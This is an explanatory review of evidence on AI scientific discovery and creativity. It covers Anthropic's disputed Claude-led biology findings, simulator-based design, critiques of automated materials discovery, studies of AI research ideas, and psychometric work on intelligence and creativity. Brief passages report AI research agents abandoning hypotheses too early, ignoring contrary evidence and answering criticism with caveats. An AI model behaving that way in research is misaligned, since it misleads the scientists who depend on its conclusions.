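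Other researchers had published the genome of one such virus in 2021 and identified the enzyme, though not the repeats or the partner gene. Nobody has shown what the system does, and Yoon and colleagues have not proved that the enzyme is active. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

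A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a company Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 that covers several reverse transcriptases, including these, and names him as a co-inventor. His group called them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages (very large viruses that infect bacteria) that carry them. Mestre says the group had also identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic did, but had not published them.

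For the last three of those years, the group had regularly used Anthropic's models. Mestre gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Claude also had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages, he told the Anadolu Agency in an interview carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He was also struck that Anthropic's agents had supported their finding with data from a 2022 experiment on viral RNA, which his group had analysed for the same purpose a year earlier.

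Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he can't show the company took his work. He told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that he now finds it more plausible that people supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point, noting that four of the six people behind Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

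The ten failed repeats are weak evidence against a leak, since a model that had learned the answer in training would probably have found it more often. But even if Anthropic is right about everything, Mestre's priority affects the question of whether AI can out-innovate humans. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that he and others in the field had known about these systems for years, so the AI did not find something that humans never could. It may well have found it faster, since the agents needed less than a day and the Copenhagen group had spent years on the enzymes. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the group was also trying to learn what the enzymes do, which Anthropic has barely started on.

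### Vaults in bacteria

Anthropic's next biological result, in early November, involved far more laboratory work. It concerned vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped particles that occur by the thousand in human cells. Leonard Rome and Nancy Kedersha discovered them in 1986, and biologists still don't know what they are for. Claude searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found candidates in 29 major groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and in viruses that infect bacteria.

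This list was only a prediction that the proteins might build vaults. To test it, the researchers chose 44 genes with Claude's help and put them into *E. coli* bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles, which confirmed only 16% of the candidates. The other 37 could still be correct, since 29 of them never yielded a protein to examine and might behave differently in the cells they came from.

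The team worked out the full structure of one particle from a virus. It has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a mammalian vault, and is shorter but holds about 25% more. The team then added two repeated segments to the protein and got a larger particle. Predicting how a change will affect a structure, making the change and measuring the result gives much stronger evidence than finding a pattern in a database.

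Claude both saved and wasted time in the laboratory. With its help, the team cut purification from three days to 90 minutes and built the first structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But Claude also suggested an additive that blocked DNA delivery and delayed the team by two weeks, as Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports. It also produced an inaccurate map of the structure after skipping a standard image-processing step, but people caught both errors.

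Outside biologists were mostly impressed by the laboratory work. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said earlier research had made the database matches unsurprising, and that the real advance was showing that the particles form. Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University thought the project owed at least as much to ordinary experiments as to AI. Rome, who had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to divide the credit between Claude and the company's money. Mestre complained again, because he had been using Claude to write software that models how such proteins assemble. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies his work influenced its analysis.

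Robots will probably not take over this kind of bench work soon. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that a machine would have to do the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that "we aren't really close".

### Design by search

Engineers can often avoid much of the bench work by using a simulator. They state the goal as a number, such as the strength of a signal, and a program generates candidate designs, simulates each one, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. The program doesn't need to understand why a design works, but the simulator must be accurate, because the search will select bad designs if simulator errors make them score well.

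The classic success is an antenna that NASA flew in 2006 on the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center designed it with an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate was a set of instructions for bending wire. The program simulated the radio pattern of each shape, kept the better shapes, and combined and altered them to make the next generation. The final design looked like a mangled paper clip. In ground tests, a pair of the first evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design.

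NASA then changed the planned orbit, so the antennas had to send their signal in different directions. The engineers changed the scoring, ran the search again, and had a new prototype in about a month. The method worked so well here because physicists have known the equations for radio waves around a metal wire since the nineteenth century, and because a test antenna costs very little to make.

In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied the same idea to a much harder problem. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and recombining them. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of a proton,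 and this change is detectable in the recombined light.

People designed that layout, but lasers, mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in an enormous number of other ways. Trying them one at a time is impractical, partly because adding or removing a mirror is an all-or-nothing change, so a program can't use small changes to find which direction is better. The physicists instead used a large grid of optical components with adjustable settings. A mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can remove one gradually by lowering its reflectivity to zero. It can then search for a layout by adjusting many continuous numbers, such as reflectivities, distances and laser power. The program started from many random settings and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the simulated noise, within realistic limits on the equipment. The physicists then removed the parts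 that made no difference.

The designs were compared with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, for several kinds of signal. The best ones could observe events in up to 50 times the volume of space. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could detect events about 3.7 times as far away (3.7³ ≈ 50), which would still be a huge gain.

These gains are all simulated, and nobody has built one of the detectors, which would need kilometres of vacuum pipe and years of adjustment. The basic optics in the simulator are well established, but real detectors also suffer from stray light, vibration and imperfect alignment. Advanced LIGO started observing in 2015 well short of its intended sensitivity. The exact factor of 50 is therefore less reliable than the finding that better layouts exist. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that one design added a three-kilometre ring for the light to circulate in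 before it reached the sensor. His team eventually worked out that the ring reduces quantum noise through a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier and nobody had tried. He estimated that using it from the start could have made LIGO 10–15% more sensitive.

Some designs from Krenn's line of work have worked in physical tests. A related program proposed an unexpectedly simple way to entangle two photons that have never interacted. Measurements on entangled photons show correlations that classical physics can't explain. Xiao-song Ma's group at Nanjing University built the set-up on an optical table and reported in December 2024 that it worked. The group could test the design so soon largely because the experiment fits in a room.

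Rocket engines and fusion reactors are harder to simulate, so hardware tests matter more. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, uses software that turns a thrust requirement into a complete engine design by applying rules that human engineers wrote. In June 2024 it test-fired a 3D-printed copper engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced about five kilonewtons of thrust, roughly enough to lift half a tonne. The test showed that the engine runs, but not that it outperforms human-designed engines. It is also weaker evidence about AI than the headlines implied, because people supplied most of the knowledge in the software.

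DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used trial and error in a simulator to train a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a fusion reactor. In experiments published in 2022, the controller ran all 19 coils of a real reactor in Lausanne. It held the plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. The simulator was good enough for that job, but holding a plasma for a second or two in a research machine is far from producing power. In October 2025, DeepMind announced similar work for SPARC, a larger reactor that Commonwealth Fusion Systems was still building.

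### Were the new materials new?

Materials science has produced the clearest warning about automated discovery. In 2023 a team at Berkeley led by Gerbrand Ceder introduced A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its software picked target compounds from computer predictions and recipes from the literature. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and a program identified the product from how it scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the software tried another. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

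Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They found that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. They also found that the simulations used for the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, although similar elements often swap places at random in a hot furnace. About two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

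Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence is partly reasonable, since the robots did mix, heat and measure the powders without help. But the critics were objecting to the paper's claim of new compounds. A-Lab made more than two of its claimed compounds a day, and at that rate a program that misreads X-ray patterns can produce many false discoveries.

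The same problem arose in 2025 with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties. The researchers asked it for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, a good match for a first attempt. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the sample was a disordered compound that chemists had first reported in 1972 and that was in the model's training data. If he is right, the measurement supports the model's ability to hit a target stiffness but is not evidence that it can find new materials.

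## Do AI systems produce new ideas or recombine old ones?

People rearrange each other's ideas, so the common objection that AI only rearranges what people have already written needs a clearer account of where new ideas come from. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009).

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together before. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and early atomic physicists pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the Sun.

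Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. The space has rules, mostly unwritten, and the explorer looks for things that the rules allow but nobody has found yet. Her scientific example is BACON, a family of programs that researchers began developing in the 1970s. BACON looked for simple mathematical patterns in measurements that scientists had made centuries earlier. Given each planet's distance from the Sun (D) and the length of its year (P), it could try D/P, then D²/P, then D³/P², and so find Kepler's third law, which states that D³/P² is the same for every planet.

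Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. For example, the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms excluded the idea that benzene is a ring. The German chemist August Kekulé proposed that it was one, and chemists spent many years exploring the compounds that his proposal allowed them to imagine.

Boden admits that the boundary between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial change to a rule allows something new, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental. She also thinks that nearly all professional scientists' work is exploration, including most of what Francis Crick and James Watson did. A machine could therefore outdo most scientists without transforming a field.

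BACON's programmers had designed it to look for mathematical relationships and try the simplest ones first, so it did not transform anything. The great creative step, as Boden says, was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all, and people had done that long before.

### Lovelace's objection

The oldest version of the sceptical argument is Ada Lovelace's, from 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

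Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that machines often took him by surprise. This is not a very good answer, since a pocket calculator can surprise anyone who has guessed a sum wrongly. He had two better ones. He doubted that anyone could be sure their own original work was not just the growth of a seed that a teacher had planted, and he proposed building machines that learn. He compared an ordinary machine to an atomic pile below its critical size, in which a stray neutron causes a small disturbance that dies away. Above the critical size, one neutron sets off a reaction that keeps growing, and Turing wondered whether a machine could respond to an idea in the same way. (He thought most human minds were below critical size too.)

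Learning weakens Lovelace's objection, because nobody writes down in advance what a trained system will do. Boden describes how researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to design oscillators in real electronic hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in. The researchers had not asked for a radio, and critics had argued that a computer program could never produce a new kind of sensor. The result was a fluke, though, and Boden doubts that researchers could get one like it on purpose.

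### Why a good student might make a poor Einstein

The modern objection is about training data. A language model first learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log p, averaged over an enormous number of tokens. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. The model therefore learns to continue a text as people probably would. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2025) that in most great discoveries and works of art, people want the most interesting result instead of the most likely one.

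Wolf based much of his argument in *The Einstein AI model*, an essay from the same year, on his own career. He had always been an excellent student who could guess the exam questions in advance. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, except fairly useless variations on known theories. He concluded that Newton and Einstein were not scaled-up good students. Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had been taught, or, as Wolf puts it, his whole training dataset.

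Wolf was answering an essay by Dario Amodei, who expects AI to compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf thought current methods would instead produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He pointed out that the hardest tests for AI models consist of questions with known answers, the kind he used to be good at.

Predicting likely text does not necessarily limit a model to conventional ideas, because what is likely depends on what came before. After a request for a strange hypothesis, a strange hypothesis is likely. A model can also combine ordinary steps to reach a new result. Wolf's remark that language models had not yet generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is outdated, given the mathematical results of 2026. But he expected something like those results, writing that AI would soon find at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs,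 and that this would not count as a paradigm shift. His main claim is that models get much practice at answering questions but very little at asking ones that sound foolish at first.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case, limited to the natural sciences. They accept that AI may work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds. They raise four objections.

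They think AI draws researchers towards problems that are easy to measure. A program can search for a battery material that conducts lithium ions well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than stability or ease of manufacture. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, and that AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. That fall is small, and a count of topics is weak evidence of how important they were.

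They also argue that scientific papers leave out much of what scientists know, such as which recipes need undocumented adjustments and which ideas several laboratories have quietly abandoned. Filling this serious gap can help. In 2016 researchers trained a model on unpublished failed experiments, and it was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making certain crystals.

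They also object that training on human preferences narrows the range of a model's ideas, and that most benchmarks test single predictions instead of long investigations. They argue that more computing power alone would not fix these problems, because a larger model would learn from the same incomplete record and from people with the same preferences.

### Machine ideas before and after anyone tries them

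In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) of Stanford carried out the first large blind comparison of human and machine research ideas. They paid 49 specialists in language processing to write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers could not recognise the AI's proposals by their prose.

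Seventy-nine specialists reviewed the proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The AI system was competing with a typical idea from each specialist rather than their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would put near the top or bottom, the predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

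A novel proposal is also of little use if the idea doesn't work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or AI idea on a topic the researcher preferred, without revealing its source. The researchers worked for an average of 103 hours each and could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They then wrote short papers, which 58 specialists reviewed blind.

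| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended slightly lower, but the final difference was not significant, with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Researchers working on AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, which might explain a little of the drop.

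*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its summary of the two studies that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the results. That is part of the explanation, but it accounts for the fall in effectiveness better than the fall in novelty, since running an experiment does not change how new an idea is. Perhaps the AI proposals sounded more original than they were, and this became obvious once somebody had to turn them into code.

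These experiments used a model from mid-2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. They are more useful as a warning that experts who rate AI ideas on paper will probably overestimate them. Most studies of AI creativity rely on such ratings alone, because carrying out even 43 small ideas took more than 4,000 hours of skilled work.

### How alike are the ideas?

The Stanford system also repeated itself. Si and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier one. Of the 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though they had shown the model the titles of its previous ideas and asked it not to repeat them.

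One remedy is to ask several different models. Bisht and colleagues tested this by giving 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asking each model for ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. Hypotheses from different companies' models were less similar than repeated answers from a single model, with an average similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.72 for the materials papers, and 0.69 compared with 0.76 for the biology papers.

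They also calculated the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of ten, which would be 1 if all ten were the same and 10 if they had nothing in common. Ten hypotheses about a materials paper from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the number only to 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

Bisht and colleagues blame preference training, in which companies adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the companies also train their models on much of the same text. The experiment also compared models only with other models, and ten human specialists who read the same paper might well suggest overlapping follow-ups.

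*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares models' ideas with those in strong human papers. The researchers gave models the titles and summaries of the earlier work behind each paper and asked for a new idea. They classified the human and machine ideas by the kind of opportunity each one used and the kind of research it proposed. The models concentrated on bridging separate lines of work and synthesising existing methods, while the human papers covered a wider range. This is fairly direct evidence that the models lean towards combinational creativity. The set-up may exaggerate the effect, though, because giving a model summaries of earlier papers and asking for an idea encourages it to combine them.

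The argument that AI will produce more innovation because people can copy it cheaply is weaker if the copies tend to have the same few ideas. Ten thousand such copies could still check a proof strategy from many angles, but they would be a poor substitute for ten thousand scientists when nobody knows what to try.

### Good hypotheses, bad research

In the Stanford study, people carried out the machine's ideas, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole project. The team chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it usually handles.

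An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's main question without the answer. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the agent's persona paper a 2 and its table paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They also started with good ideas, and both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Both papers received their highest or joint-highest detailed mark for originality.

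The agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and gave up too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than four days left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

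The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. David Africa, one of the graders, said that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also say the team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck. They repeated the test on the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes but used up its $3,000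 in just over two days. They plan further tests with newer models.

Still, the agents failed at a different stage than Wolf's argument would suggest. Their initial ideas were reasonable, but they could not tell whether a failure meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. Bisht and colleagues cite similar results from more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their position after a refutation in only 26%.

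### Selection and trial and error

Defenders of machine creativity can accept most of these results and still reject the conclusion. Boden's examples suggest that recombination is a normal part of good science. Bisht and colleagues mention that Claude Shannon founded information theory by combining probability theory with electrical engineering, and they accept that language models can make connections of that kind. Even if the models only combine existing ideas, they could still produce much of what scientists value.

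Computers can combine ideas more easily than they can recognise which combinations are good. Boden wrote in 2009 that a computer could combine concepts "until kingdom come", but that few of the results would be interesting, because it lacked the rich store of knowledge that people use to recognise a good one. She therefore thought that combinational creativity, the easiest kind for people, would be the hardest for AI. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from text, but they have not always judged ideas well. In the 2024 Stanford study, the best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers' ratings only 53% of the time. When a person selected ideas from the same machine-generated pool, the set was mostly different from the machine's own selection and had a higher average overall score, 5.34 compared with 4.85.

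This probably explains much of why the agents succeeded in mathematics but failed in the NeurIPS test. If an agent tries a thousand routes to a proof, Lean can reject every invalid one, but there is no such filter for a thousand proposed research projects. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment rejected both papers, but both were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

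The other reply is that modern AI systems do more than imitate. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for how well they worked, and becomes more likely to repeat the successful ones. It can find strategies that appear nowhere in human data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, including one about the board game Go. In 2016, on move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make it only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the person operating the program had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

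A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study and use these new sequences.

Wolf called move 37 a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. In his view, the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go. The distinction is fair, but drawing it means giving up the claim that machines can only rearrange human ideas. AlphaGo Zero explored ways of playing Go further than people had, without any human games to copy.

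Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach language models mathematics and programming, where a computer can score many of the answers. The effect on creativity depends on what is rewarded. A model rewarded for pleasing human raters will tend to lose ideas that look absurd to them, whereas a program rewarded for winning can keep an absurd-looking move.

### Changing the rules

People supplied the question in all of these experiments. The Stanford researchers set the topics, Kirgis and colleagues provided the central question of a finished paper, and Bisht and colleagues asked for extensions of published work. The famous mathematical problems of 2026 also came from people, who had stated them decades earlier. Among these, the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came closest to overturning a belief, but computer scientists had posed that question.

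The evidence therefore shows that current models clearly have combinational creativity, and that they have a great deal of exploratory creativity where a computer can check the results. There is almost no evidence about transformational creativity in science. Nobody has shown that a language model can correctly reject one of a field's basic assumptions on its own initiative, but there has been no good test of this either.

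Bisht and colleagues suspect that models would be bad at recognizing valid results that contradict their training data. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for crystals with a regularly repeating structure. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the result. It might have, but many human experts rejected it too, and Shechtman did not receive his Nobel prize until 2011. The result was eventually accepted because he was stubborn and others checked his work. If different companies' models would all reject the same results, a field that relied on them might have nobody to persist as Shechtman did.

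Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it could not know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. This is difficult because developers train models on nearly everything published. Kirgis and colleagues avoided that problem by using unpublished papers. A version of their test closer to Wolf's idea would describe the state of a field just before an unpublished breakthrough and let the agent decide what to ask.

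Somebody would still have to recognise a good question when the agent produced one. Boden points out that people often reject transformational ideas at first because such ideas break accepted rules. Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent deadly fevers in new mothers by washing their hands.

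## Does creativity rise with intelligence?

A superintelligence would be creative by definition, but developers can't infer from this whether making a model better at reasoning will also make it better at coming up with ideas. Most of the evidence on that question comes from psychological tests of people.

### What the correlations mean

Intelligence tests mostly ask questions with one right answer. The most common creativity test, the Alternate Uses Task, asks people to list uses for an everyday object such as a shoe or an umbrella, often within two minutes. Scorers count the answers, a measure called fluency, or rate their originality. The task tests divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas in answer to an open prompt. Inventors probably need something that it measures, but the task doesn't require anyone to invent anything.

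*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig et al., 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an overall correlation of r = .25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Intelligence and divergent thinking therefore share about 6% of their variation (.25²). People with an IQ of 130 are two standard deviations above average, since the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 IQ points. With r = .25, they would score, on average, only half a standard deviation above the mean in divergent thinking, which is better than about 69% of people.

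A weak correlation makes a bigger difference at the extremes. If IQ and divergent thinking scores both follow bell curves, someone with an IQ of 145 has about a 5% chance of being in the top 1% for divergent thinking, roughly six times the 0.8% chance for someone of average IQ.

The link with actual achievement looks weaker. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 117 correlations from 30 studies with a total of 21,748 people. Most of these studies used questionnaires in which people reported their accomplishments in fields from dance to scientific discovery. The overall correlation was .16, which means intelligence accounted for less than 3% of the variation in achievement. The correlation was .19 for science and engineering, .09 for the arts and .06 for everyday creativity such as cooking and humour.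 Science came out highest perhaps because scientists have to learn a lot of difficult material before they can contribute anything.

The achievement figure probably understates the relationship, partly because the tests are imprecise. If people would get noticeably different scores on another day, the noise hides some of the real correlation. The usual correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

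where a reliability of 1 means no measurement error. Gerwig and colleagues had already applied this. They assumed reliabilities of .78 and .79 where a study reported none, so their .25 corresponds to roughly .20 before correction. The same adjustment raises the achievement figure from .16 to about .21. Serban, Kepes and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and creativity*, looked only at adults, with 65,829 people in 135 samples and a wider mix of creativity measures. They found .27 before correction and .33 after.

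The correlation between intelligence and creativity also depends on the testing conditions. Gerwig and colleagues found no significant correlation when people took a divergent-thinking test as a game. The correlation was between .31 and .37 when people took it under test conditions, were told to be creative, and were scored on originality. Some of the disagreement in this field is therefore about what to measure, and a single number for the correlation is a bit misleading.

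Another problem with the achievement studies is that their participants were 27 on average, and few people have patents or major discoveries by that age. But measuring achievement later in life does not always produce a stronger correlation. Karwowski and colleagues describe a study in which 1,594 people took a reasoning test as children and reported their creative achievements at age 52. The correlation between test scores and achievements was only .05.

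### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence only up to a certain level, often put near IQ 120. If this were true of minds in general, making an already clever machine cleverer might not make it more creative.

Many researchers credit the threshold hypothesis to the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, but Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that he actually thought a high IQ was almost necessary for high divergent thinking but did not guarantee it. On a graph with IQ along the bottom and creativity up the side, the points would fill a triangle, with low creativity scores at every IQ and high ones only at high IQs. Average creativity can rise steadily across such a triangle, with no break at an IQ of 120 or anywhere else. Guilford later examined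 the graphs from two large studies and concluded that they did not support a threshold.

*Is creativity without intelligence possible?* (2016) found some support for the original triangle claim. It tested the claim on eight studies with 12,255 people, using a method designed to detect necessary conditions. Weiss and colleagues object that this method ignores sampling error and that a few unusual people can change its result.

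The best-known modern case for a threshold comes from Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*. They tested 297 adults and used segmented regression, which fits two connected straight lines to the data and estimates the breakpoint where they meet. The breakpoint was near IQ 85 for the number of ideas, near 100 for a modest standard of originality, and near 120 for a more demanding one. They found no threshold for creative achievement, the measure closest to innovation, which makes it harder to use the study as evidence that intelligence stops mattering.

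Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold in two other datasets, with 456 young people in Austria and 438 adults. They checked whether the spread of creativity scores changed with IQ, ran a segmented regression, and fitted a model at successive points along the IQ scale, each time giving most weight to people near that point. None of the three methods showed a threshold. But only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second had IQs above 120, so the analyses could easily have missed a modest change in the relationship above that level.

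The older method was to split people at IQ 120 and compare the correlation between IQ and creativity in the two groups. This can make a threshold appear where none exists, because correlations shrink when everyone in a group has similar scores. If the relationship were linear, with a correlation of .25 in the whole population, the correlation would be about .21 among people below IQ 120 and about .10 among people above it, where the spread of IQ is only 40% as large as in the whole population. With 45 people in the upper group, a researcher could not reliably distinguish .10 from zero. The same effect weakens correlations in any study that recruits only university students. Of the nine earlier studies that Weiss and colleagues list, five reported a threshold, but the two that deliberately included many gifted people did not.

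The largest recent test had a slightly different result. In *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 from an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. They found no significant break at an IQ of 120, and the best single breakpoint was at 102. The number of uses students listed in the Alternate Uses Task rose with IQ on both sides of that point, by about one use per ten IQ points below it and about 0.3 above it.

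The bend may be real, since it appeared in several types of analysis, but a model with a bend fit only slightly better than a straight line on the main statistical criterion. The bend also moved with age, from an IQ of about 110 in children under ten to 95 in the oldest group. Chiang and colleagues counted ideas without rating their originality, so their result is limited as evidence about invention. It seems plausible that other groups would also show diminishing returns in the number of ideas, but a hard stop at 120 looks wrong.

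### Differences within the top 1%

Ordinary IQ tests are poor at separating the very able from the extraordinarily able, because both get nearly every question right. In the 1970s, the American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for students several years older. Children who would all have scored near the top of a normal test for their age got widely different scores.

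*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1% of ability, for more than 25 years. Those with higher maths scores by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This pattern held among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate when each group was examined separately, so high scorers' additional education alone doesn't explain it.

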